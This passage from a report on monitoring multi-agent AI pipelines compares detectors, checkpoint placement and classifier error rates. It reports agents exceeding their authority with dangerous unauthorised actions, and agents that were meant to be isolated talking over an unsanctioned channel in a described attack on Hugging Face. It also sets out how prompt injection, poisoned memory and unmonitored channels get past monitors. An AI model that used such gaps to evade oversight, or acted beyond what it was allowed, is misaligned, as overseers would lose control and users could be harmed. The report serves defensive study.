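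Training a model to follow instructions seemed to make this worse. The most certain 20% or so of wrong answers had a certainty of at least 0.5 for the basic Mistral model and at least 0.9 for its instruction-trained version. A larger Gemma model was no better than a smaller one.

*HACK*, a 2025 follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, found a similar range of 9% to 43%. Its models included LLaMA-3.1-8B, the base version of a model that Zhang and colleagues used. These percentages aren't miss rates for the confidence method, because both studies used other measures of certainty and left out questions that the model couldn't answer.

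The researcher agent could easily make its error with high token confidence. If it copies $71.2 billion from the wrong row of a table, or from a filing that someone has altered, it probably assigns each digit about the same probability as when it copies the right figure. Token confidence seems more useful for claims that a model has to work out or remember than for those it copies.

### Signals that fade from round to round

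Zhang and colleagues also tracked how well each signal told compromised agents from honest ones over three rounds of discussion. The table shows their results for disguised messages. They don't name the measure, but it appears to be AUROC, which they use elsewhere in the paper.

| Round | Embeddings, no pruning | Confidence, no pruning | Embeddings, with pruning | Confidence, with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
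| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Without pruning, embeddings were little better than guessing from the start, and confidence was nearly useless by the third round. Pruning low-confidence messages before delivery preserved most of the confidence signal. Conspicuous attackers remained easy to find even without pruning, with third-round values of 0.90 for embeddings and 0.86 for confidence.

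The signals fade because honest agents repeat what they have read, so their messages start to resemble the attacker's. Part of the drop comes from how the agents are labeled. A detector that flags an honest agent's message for repeating a false claim gets a worse score because the agent isn't compromised, even though stopping that message at a checkpoint would be useful.

The signals lasted longer in sparsely connected teams. In a chain, AUROC fell below the researchers' threshold in round 3, and the attack success rate was 18%. In a fully connected team, AUROC was already below the threshold in round 1, and the attack success rate was 48%. Randomly connected teams fell in between or did slightly better than the chain, depending on how many links they had. Weaker detection is only part of the reason attacks succeed more often in dense teams, because a compromised agent there also reaches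 more colleagues directly.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, offer a model of why links matter. Let β be the chance that an error passes along a link in one round, and δ the chance that an agent drops an error it has adopted. An error that starts in a few agents grows when

β × ρ > δ

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the communication graph, which measures how strongly its links feed messages back into the team. With five fully connected agents, ρ is 4. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to decentralised teams, so β × ρ is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above δ.

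In a one-way pipeline, no message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the condition is never met. An error can still travel to the end and make the final report wrong without being amplified. With the β of 0.92 fitted to layered teams, it would survive three handoffs with probability 0.92³, or 78%.

Ordinary mistakes also take hold early in a discussion. Pitre and colleagues studied 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and found that errors peaked in round 2, when agents first saw each other's answers. Across their question-answering datasets, only about a third of teams that began with a wrong majority ended with the right answer.

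However, acting early means acting on weaker evidence. Pitre and colleagues tried to predict one round ahead when a team would agree too soon. A rule that raised a warning whenever agents disagreed caught 97% of cases, but its precision was 45%, about the same as the share of debates that had the problem. A trained model had 60% precision and caught 69% of cases.

### Planted errors along a pipeline

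Singh and Pawar measured how error signals fade along the four-agent financial pipeline. Before testing where to place checks, they ran two detectors on every agent's output without correcting anything. One was an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which couldn't see the filings and had to judge by plausibility. The other was a program they call a retrieval check, which compared numbers with those in the reference answers, the quoted evidence and the researcher's output from before the errors were planted. The table shows how many of the 346 planted errors each detector caught.

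| Output inspected | LLM judge | Retrieval check | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the analyst turned raw figures into changes and ratios. To recognise an 8.3% rise as wrong, a checker has to redo the calculation from the right figures. The reviewer altered little, so detection stayed almost the same at that stage.

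Some of the 82 errors that neither detector caught in the final output had probably disappeared, although Singh and Pawar say that they survived undetected. When there were no checks in their later trial, which used a different model for the agents, the planted numbers remained in 92.2% of the analyst's outputs but only 65.9% of the writer's. The detection rate therefore falls both because errors become harder to recognise and because some are no longer there. A missing number can still leave traces, for instance if the writer omits the cost figure but keeps the 8.3% rise.

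The retrieval check's results are close to a best case, because it had access to the answers. The judge's results are harder to assess because the paper gives no false-alarm rate. A judge that objected to most large figures, correct or not, would catch most of the planted ones.

Detection on the researcher's output was higher with better models, ranging from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B, but still not high enough. The four models with separate results for each error type caught 71% to 98% of wrong percentages but only 49% to 86% of wrong dollar amounts, which more often look plausible. The planted dollar amounts were 15% to 40% off, while the Boeing figure is only 12.8% off, so a judge without the filing would probably miss it more often than these models missed the planted amounts.

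### Where to put the checks

Zhang et al. and Singh and Pawar both conclude that early checks work best, but the signals they studied faded for different reasons. In the discussions, honest agents came to sound like the attacker, which made it harder to tell which agents were compromised. In the pipeline, it became harder to tell whether a figure was wrong because each agent rewrote the previous one's work. A discussing team therefore needs a check before agents read each other's first answers, and a pipeline needs one before the first agent that turns facts into something else.

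Both studies introduced the fault at the start, which favours early checks. A check on the researcher can't catch an analyst's arithmetic error or tampering with the writer's instructions.

Singh and Pawar's figures support later checks more strongly than their conclusion suggests. When they ran a check at every handoff, the checks after the researcher, analyst and writer caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted numbers. They conclude that the check after the writer isn't worth running when resources are tight. But those percentages are of all the planted numbers, including ones that earlier checks had already removed. The planted numbers were still present in 96.8%, 70.2% and 24.6% of cases when each check ran, so the checks caught roughly 78%, 74% and 43% of those that remained. The check after the analyst was nearly as effective as the one after the researcher, and it would be the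 first chance to stop an error that first appeared in the analyst's work.

More checks also produce more false alarms per run, so a company may prefer one thorough check near the source and cheaper ones later. *How Much Does Correctness Cost?* (2026) treats this as a budgeting problem in which a few strong, expensive models correct a large group of cheap agents. In its mathematical model, repeatedly buying the corrector that reduces error most per dollar achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest error reduction possible within the budget.

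The check that uses the fewest resources may fail at the same time as the agent it inspects. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models a choice between a low-resource test that depends on the agents' own tools and an independent reviewer that uses more resources. If the Boeing checkpoint fetched the filing through the same faulty tool as the researcher, both would read $71.2 billion and the check would pass. Fetching the filing by a separate route would avoid this shared fault, and disguised wording in the researcher's message would not affect the comparison.

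## Trials of ways to reduce the cost of false alarms

The harm from a false alarm depends partly on how the pipeline responds to it. The pipeline may discard a good output, wait for a person to read it, or continue with a warning attached. Researchers can test these responses just as they test detectors. One common approach is layered checking, in which a fast check inspects everything and a slower one examines only some cases.

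### How LumiMAS reads a team's logs

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, tested layered checking on teams of three to five agents that did jobs such as planning trips, writing Instagram posts and summarising house inspections. Their software logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model, every use of a tool and every error. It then extracts two kinds of features:

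- Execution features are 35 numbers for each agent's turn, such as its duration, its longest pause, the tokens it used, its failed tool calls and how often it repeated an action.
- Text features are embeddings of what the model wrote, one for each call.

For each kind, a neural network called an autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild the features of normal runs. A third autoencoder combines the two compressed versions. LumiMAS raises an alarm when the reconstruction error is high, as GUARDIAN does, but it learns from earlier runs instead of the conversation in progress.

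The text features come from MiniLM-L6, the embedding model that did little better than guessing on questions about numbers, so the false Boeing figure would probably go unnoticed unless the researcher agent also behaved oddly, for example by skipping the filing and finishing early.

Solomon and colleagues ran seven tests with GPT-4o-mini agents, each on 100 normal and 100 faulty runs. On average, the combined detector caught 76.8% of faulty runs and flagged 26.7% of normal ones. It did best when a web page lured an agent into following one link after another, which changed the shape of the whole run. In that test, it caught 94.2% of faulty runs and flagged 6.0% of normal ones. It did worse than guessing when someone had poisoned the agents' document database, catching 60.8% of faulty runs but flagging 65.4% of normal ones.

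These false-alarm rates are high partly because Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 score on data in which half the runs were faulty. A company that is rarely attacked would need a stricter threshold and would miss more attacks.

The detector also needs retraining after some changes to the pipeline. Adding a weather tool to the trip planner raised the false-alarm rate from 25% to 89%, while rewording one agent's description raised it only to 27%.

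### What the second stage cleared

When the detector flags a run, a language model reads the log and assigns one of six labels: benign, bias, hallucination, direct prompt injection, indirect prompt injection or memory poisoning. A "benign" label cancels the alarm. The table gives the combined detector's results in one set of runs, before and after this second stage. The last column, calculated from the catch rates, is the share of correctly flagged runs whose alarms the second stage wrongly cancelled.

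| Fault | Faulty runs caught | Normal runs flagged | Wrongly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 63% → 58% | 10% → 2% | 8% |
| Bias | 69% → 62% | 37% → 31% | 10% |
| Injected misinformation | 90% → 75% | 27% → 7% | 17% |
| Injection that wastes resources | 100% → 83% | 27% → 4% | 17% |
| Injected backdoor | 51% → 50% | 27% → 4% | 2% |
| Instructions in a web page | 97% → 85% | 3% → 0% | 12% |
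| Poisoned memory | 64% → 60% | 64% → 22% | 6% |

Solomon and colleagues report an average reduction of about 60% in the false-alarm rate and call the loss of detection slight. In these seven tests, the average catch rate fell from 76% to 68%, so the second stage let through about 11% of the faulty runs that the detector had caught. That loss may be acceptable for biased answers but not for an agent that can transfer money.

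A stricter threshold on the first detector would also have reduced false alarms, but the detector would have missed more anomalies. The fairest test of a second stage would compare it with this simpler change, with both set to the same false-alarm rate.

The classifier was much better at recognising normal runs than at identifying the type of fault. It labelled 95% of benign runs and 78% of biased ones correctly, but got most runs with poisoned memory or instructions hidden in a web page wrong. It often mislabelled deliberate manipulation as ordinary hallucination.

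This confusion doesn't cause the run to be released, because a hallucination still counts as a fault. But the confusion matters if the label determines the response. Rerunning the agent is a sensible remedy for a hallucination, but an agent misled by a poisoned document will probably read the same document again. A company could use the classifier only to clear benign runs and treat all others as possible attacks.

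### The reviewers' workload

In the example of 10,000 handoffs a day, the checkpoint raises about 738 flags, of which about 8 are real. At five minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags takes 61 hours, enough work for nearly eight people working eight-hour days.

Suppose a second stage removes 60% of the false alarms and releases no compromised outputs. About 300 flags remain, which take 25 hours to review, so the company needs about three reviewers instead of eight. But precision rises only from 1.1% to 2.8%, so the reviewers still read about 35 false alarms for each real compromise.

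A real second stage will also release some compromised outputs. The cost rule for single alarms shows how many it can release before it does more harm than good. Take the cost of quarantining one good output as one unit. The second stage spares 438 good outputs a day, which saves 438 units. If it releases a share r of the 8.4 compromised outputs that the first check caught, and each costs C units, it loses 8.4 × r × C. It saves more than it loses when

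r < 438 / (8.4 × C), or about 52 / C

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Largest share it can wrongly release |
|---|---|
| 100 | 52% |
| 200 | 26% |
| 500 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

If the second stage released 11% of the caught compromises, as LumiMAS's did on average, about one a day would get through. The second stage would still be worth using unless a miss was more than about 450 times as harmful as a false alarm. These estimates are rough because LumiMAS classified whole runs, not single handoffs, and its release rate varied from 2% to 17% depending on the kind of fault.

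A second stage can also make a checkpoint worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be. When a miss costs 50 units, quarantining every flagged output costs 809 units a day, while delivering everything costs 500. If a second stage removes 60% of the false alarms, the checkpoint costs less than 500 units a day as long as that stage releases no more than about 31% of the compromises.

It is harder to measure what share of real compromises a second stage wrongly releases. By the rule of three, showing that the share is below 5% requires the second stage to review about 60 correctly flagged compromises without releasing any. A company that catches eight compromises a day could collect that many in about a week if it knew which flags were real, but most companies would have to plant test compromises.

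The calculation leaves out the cost of running the second stage. LumiMAS's classifier used an average of about 5,600 to 43,000 tokens per run, depending on the application, and took 7 to 13 seconds. That is a small cost compared with five minutes of a person's time.

### Agent-Sentry's three layers

LumiMAS checks every alarm a second time. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) uses its slow check only when its fast checks are inconclusive. It protects single agents from prompt injections by inspecting each tool call that has an outside effect, such as sending money or email. It relies on provenance, a record of where each value in the call came from.

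1. A classifier made of many small decision trees looks at 17 features, such as how many sensitive values came from untrusted text and how many appear in the user's request. It estimates the probability that the call is malicious. The system allows the call if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it at 0.66 or above, and otherwise passes it to the next layer.
2. An allowlist records recipients, account numbers and similar values from earlier legitimate runs. The second layer allows calls whose sensitive values it can verify and passes on the rest. It never blocks a call.
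3. An LLM judge compares the call with the user's request and reads short excerpts from any untrusted source. It makes the final decision.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a file, and the file contains a new account number. The first layer gives an uncertain result because the number came from untrusted text, and the second layer has no record of it. The judge can allow the payment because the user asked for it and the file looks like an ordinary bill.

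Sequeira and colleagues replayed 3,299 normal runs and 2,081 successful attacks from seven agents to test the system on tasks it had not trained on. The first layer decided 96.1% of the tool calls, the second 0.8% and the judge 3.1%. The system blocked 96.8% of attacks and wrongly stopped 3.6% of normal runs. A version with hand-written detectors instead of decision trees blocked 95.3% of attacks and wrongly stopped 10.7% of normal runs, and the judge decided 31.0% of the calls.

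The full system's main benefit was speed. It added an average of 0.07 seconds per run, while sending every call to the judge added 2.4 seconds. With a carefully tuned prompt, the judge by itself blocked 95.4% of attacks and stopped only 2.0% of normal runs, fewer false alarms than the three layers together. With a basic prompt, the same model blocked 75.5% of attacks and stopped 18.0% of normal runs.

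The difference in false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If 10 of a company's 2,500 daily runs were compromised, about 10% of the layered system's alarms would be correct, compared with about 16% of the tuned judge's.

The difference probably arises because the judge never reviews the calls that the first layer blocks with confidence, so it can't correct any that were blocked by mistake. A company could send the blocked calls to the judge too, which would take little extra time if attacks were rare. Anthropic uses a similar order in Claude Code, its coding agent, where a fast filter checks each action and slower reasoning follows only if the filter flags it.

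Agent-Sentry did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Sequeira and colleagues tested it on 670 runs from AgentDojo and another benchmark, AgentDyn, without training it on either. It still blocked 90.9% of attacks, but it also stopped 35.6% of normal runs, ten times the earlier rate. The version with hand-written detectors stopped 20.9% of them. Many of the new requests, such as "pay the bill", left every detail to an untrusted file, so legitimate calls looked like injected ones. With only 126 normal runs, the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is too large to be chance.

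The paper's summary gives better figures for these benchmarks, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of normal runs allowed, but they come from a version fitted to the same runs it was tested on. When Sequeira and colleagues held back a fifth of the runs at a time for testing, it allowed 87.1% of normal runs.

Agent-Sentry would not stop the false Boeing figure, because the researcher only passes text to the analyst and takes no outside action. A fake invoice that looked exactly like a real one could also get past the judge. The agent itself reports where each value came from. The software checks some of these reports against the source text, but a confused or manipulated agent could still mislead it.

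### Four responses to a flag

These trials mostly test which flags to uphold. What to do with an upheld flag is a separate choice.

| Response | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | The pipeline loses good work, and may stop | The bad output does no harm, but nothing replaces it |
| Hold for review | The output is late, and a person spends time on it | A reviewer can stop or correct it, if they recognise the problem |
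| Run the stage again | The company pays for extra computing, and may get a worse output | A random error may disappear, but a compromise will often recur |
| Deliver with a warning | The next agent may give good work too little weight | The next agent may use the bad output anyway |

The best evidence on drawbacks is for discarding. Agent-Sentry's blocks would have ended 3.6% of normal runs on familiar kinds of task and 35.6% on unfamiliar ones. These were replays, so they don't show whether an agent would have found another legitimate way to finish after a block. In the DynaTrust trial, isolating an agent after one failed check lost far more benign work than letting agents regain trust. Discarding less can also save work, as when Safin and colleagues' Observer deleted only the suspect claims from a message.

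Holding an output for review protects good work if a reviewer reaches it in time, so it suits a financial report due tomorrow better than a reply to a customer waiting in a chat. A reviewer who has just cleared 35 false alarms may approve a bad output out of habit, which does the same harm as a classifier wrongly releasing it.

Solomon and colleagues provide some evidence on rerunning a stage, although they did it to detect hallucinations, not to respond to flags. They had each agent repeat its task three times and flagged the original answer if it disagreed with the majority. This flagged 82.6% of runs with hallucinations but also 46.4% of runs without any. Five repeats took 24 seconds instead of 13 and were hardly better, flagging 84.2% of runs with hallucinations and 47.4% of runs without any.

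A company could repeat a stage only when the detector flags its output, then release that output if the repeats agree with it. At the rates for three repeats, this would clear 53.6% of false alarms and release 17.4% of the real errors flagged, if the repeats' mistakes were independent of the detector's. LumiMAS's classifier did better on the hallucination test, where it cleared 80% of false alarms and released 8% of the errors the detector had caught.

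Repeating the stage would work much less well against a compromised researcher. If the filing had been altered, each run would probably return $71.2 billion, and the agreement between runs would make the false figure look more reliable.

A warning is the mildest response. For example, according to the technology blog gu-log (2026), Claude Code adds a warning to a tool result that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, but still lets the agent read the result. A warning may do little unless the receiving agent is also told how to use it, as with the trust scores in Sarker and colleagues' negotiations.

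An invented example shows how effective warnings have to be to work better than quarantine. Suppose that quarantining a good output costs one unit, a warning on it costs a tenth of a unit, and a miss costs 200 units. In the example of 738 flags, 729 are false, so quarantining every flagged output costs 729 units a day. Warnings on the good outputs cost only 73 units, but the 8.4 compromised outputs still reach the next agent. Warnings are the better choice only if they prevent at least 61% of the harm from those outputs, or about 92% if a miss costs 1,000 units.

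## Evidence from deployed systems and incidents

Few companies publish error rates from real use, and the available rates mostly concern agents' actions, not handoffs. Error rates are also harder to measure in real use than in experiments, where researchers plant the faults and can therefore count misses and false alarms. A company that runs a checkpoint on real work has to find out which alarms were right, and it may never learn about attacks that didn't raise an alarm.

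### Monitoring that reports afterwards

Google has a monitoring service for companies' agents called Agent Anomaly Detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported its announcement in April 2026, and in September it was still in private preview, with access on request. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

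1. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan all the traffic and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A further analysis, which uses a language model, examines the record of each unusual session, decides whether it is a threat and explains why.
3. If a case needs a closer look, the service analyses individual tool calls and their parameters.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent with a tool that lists inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session may contain no errors and break no explicit rule. The first layer of Google's system flags the session for its many repeated calls, and the second identifies it as systematic scraping. The system then reports a critical finding with a probability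 of 95% and suggests remedies, such as limiting that user's access to the tool.

Google Cloud defines the 95% score as the likelihood that the session contains a true anomaly, but its overview of the service gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether 95 of every 100 such findings would be correct. Even a true anomaly could be harmless, for example if an employee was checking the stock before an audit.

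The service reads logs outside the live path to avoid slowing the agents down, so it does not hold handoffs. Developers can add code that retrieves the findings and blocks later tool calls, or stops a later turn, when severity and probability exceed chosen limits. This could limit the damage in a long session. In the Boeing pipeline, however, the analyst would already have the researcher's figure, and the report might be finished before the finding arrived.

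The language model examines only the sessions the first layer picks out, so it can't catch what that layer misses, which would probably include a figure the researcher had miscopied.

Salesforce, a business software company, has a monitor for agents that its customers build. Its data scientists Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang described it in a talk, "1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts" (listed in Handelman, 2026, *[un]prompted 2026*). According to notes on the talk, ai-era.pages.dev's *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, the system handles about 1.8 million prompts a day and raises fewer than 30 alerts, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours.

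If those are daily alerts, even 30 false ones would be only 1 for every 60,000 prompts, few enough for people to read. But the counts don't show how many alerts were right or how many attacks raised no alert. The monitor compares behaviour with what is normal at three levels, including the agent and the customer's organisation. According to the notes, it is nearly impossible for behaviour to be unusual at all three by chance. That would be true only if the levels were close to independent, and a legitimate new project could easily look unusual at all of them at once.

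### AWS's guidance on isolating agents

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes guidance for companies that build agent systems, but it reports no trial of whether following that guidance reduces harm.

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline of normal behaviour for each agent, because generic thresholds cause false alarms or missed anomalies. For example, a company might track how many emails a customer-support agent sends and how many commands a coding agent runs. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies* also recommends baselines for each workflow, covering how often agents exchange messages, the error rate for each pair of agents, and changes in which agents communicate.

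When an anomaly exceeds a set severity, AWS recommends that software isolate the agent within minutes, in this order:

1. Save a copy of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations, so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's own logs.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials. Stopping the agent is not enough, because someone could restart it with the same permissions.
3. Notify the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a fallback.

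Staff should also be able to isolate or restore an agent by hand, and AWS advises requiring more than one person to authorise a restoration. It recommends testing the whole procedure every quarter.

Isolating an agent automatically but requiring several people's approval to restore it makes sense against an attacker, but it makes false alarms more disruptive. In the example of 10,000 handoffs, isolating an agent after every flag would remove a good one about 729 times a day. AWS recommends isolation only after severe anomalies, but it doesn't say what false-alarm rate to expect at a given severity. It also recommends baselines that adapt to normal variation, but like self-adjusting thresholds, these can miss gradual changes.

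### Claude Code's checks on subagents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. In its auto mode, a language-model classifier decides which risky actions may go ahead, so the user does not have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier also runs at both ends of a handoff to a subagent.

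The classifier can block a task when the main agent delegates it. This check is necessary because the subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never wanted would look authorised from then on.

When the subagent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case something it read contained a prompt injection. If the classifier flags a problem, Claude Code still delivers the results, but with a security warning at the top. Unlike the first check, this one cannot block a handoff. Anthropic publishes no error rates for either check.

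The classifier normally reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or tool results. Anthropic leaves out the last two so that a persuasive agent or an injected instruction can't influence the verdict. In the Boeing pipeline, a check like this could confirm that the researcher had opened the filing, but the $71.2 billion figure would not be in its input.

The classifier now covers a large amount of work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode. A main agent in auto mode also overrides any permission mode a developer set for a subagent.

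### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic publishes a table of error rates for the classifier's decisions on tool calls. The table lists the fast filter separately from the slower reasoning that runs when the filter flags a call.

| | Good actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Bad actions missed (52 real cases) | Bad actions missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
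| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 10,000 tool calls came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. In the 52 real cases, the agent tried to take a dangerous action that the user had not authorised. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The synthetic cases were attempts to send private data to outsiders.

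The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms but also released about 11% of the bad actions the filter had caught. LumiMAS's second stage released the same share on average. If 1 tool call in 1,000 were dangerous, the reasoning stage would raise precision from about 1.1% to 17%, leaving roughly five false alarms for each correct one. Anthropic doesn't report how common dangerous calls are.

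The 17% miss rate corresponds to about nine cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it probably underrepresents dangerous actions that look routine, and the classifier may miss those more often.

The 0.4% false-alarm rate comes from a much larger sample, but Anthropic doesn't explain who decided which of the 10,000 calls were good. It also doesn't say whether those calls include file reads and edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among the calls the classifier examined was higher than 0.4%.

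In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change may not have agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared version history. Consent could be harder to judge in a longer pipeline, where later agents may know the user's request only from another agent's summary.

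A false alarm usually does little harm in Claude Code. The agent receives the reason the classifier blocked the action and tries to find a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

### Comparisons with human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and each received one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5%.

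This is good evidence that people approve requests out of habit, which matters for any checkpoint that sends its alarms to a reviewer. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier refused.

Anthropic took real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The sample also excludes every session the safety systems failed to flag, so neither figure is a miss rate.

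At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful without slowing legitimate work, but the figure combines correct blocks with false alarms, so it could equally support the opposite conclusion.

Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts at prompt injection, and none succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against those models without it, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

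Anthropic chose which of these results to publish about its own product. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test with less favourable results. The test's 128 scenarios varied, among other things, how much damage a mistake could do. A Claude model labelled the agent's 253 actions, and people verified the labels. Auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 that did not (19.8%).

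These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but the scenarios were built to put the system under pressure, so they don't represent ordinary use. Part of the difference also comes from what the classifier examines. Only 160 of the actions were of a type it checks, and it missed 64 of the 91 it should have caught among them (70.3%). The other 51 misses never reached the classifier, so a more accurate one would not have caught them.

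### Channels outside the checkpoints

Agents can also communicate outside the handoffs that a checkpoint inspects, and the checkpoint will miss this however accurate it is. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, found that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated over an unsanctioned channel.

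If the researcher and the writer in the Boeing pipeline share a storage folder, the researcher could send the analyst the correct figure and leave the false one in the folder for the writer. Every signature would be valid and every inspected message would look normal. A useful communication graph therefore has to include the links the designers intended and every other place where one agent can leave something for another to read.

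Channels that a checkpoint doesn't monitor also reduce its catch rate. If a checkpoint catches 84.1% of the compromised outputs it inspects, but a fifth of all compromised outputs travel through other channels, it catches only 67% overall. It never catches a compromised agent that always uses those other channels.

One incident can't show how often agents find such channels, or whether checks between stages would have prevented this attack. The investigators acknowledge that their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity and that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse the rest. Collecting more incidents would not by itself show what share go undetected, because the collection would include only those that someone had detected.

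Monitoring services have gaps in coverage too. Google's service doesn't discover agents that run outside its platform, so a pipeline that used one outside agent would be only partly monitored. AWS recommends an alert whenever agents communicate along an unexpected path, which would help if the company's logs recorded that path. Removing shared storage and permissions that the agents don't need would close some of these paths without any need for detection.
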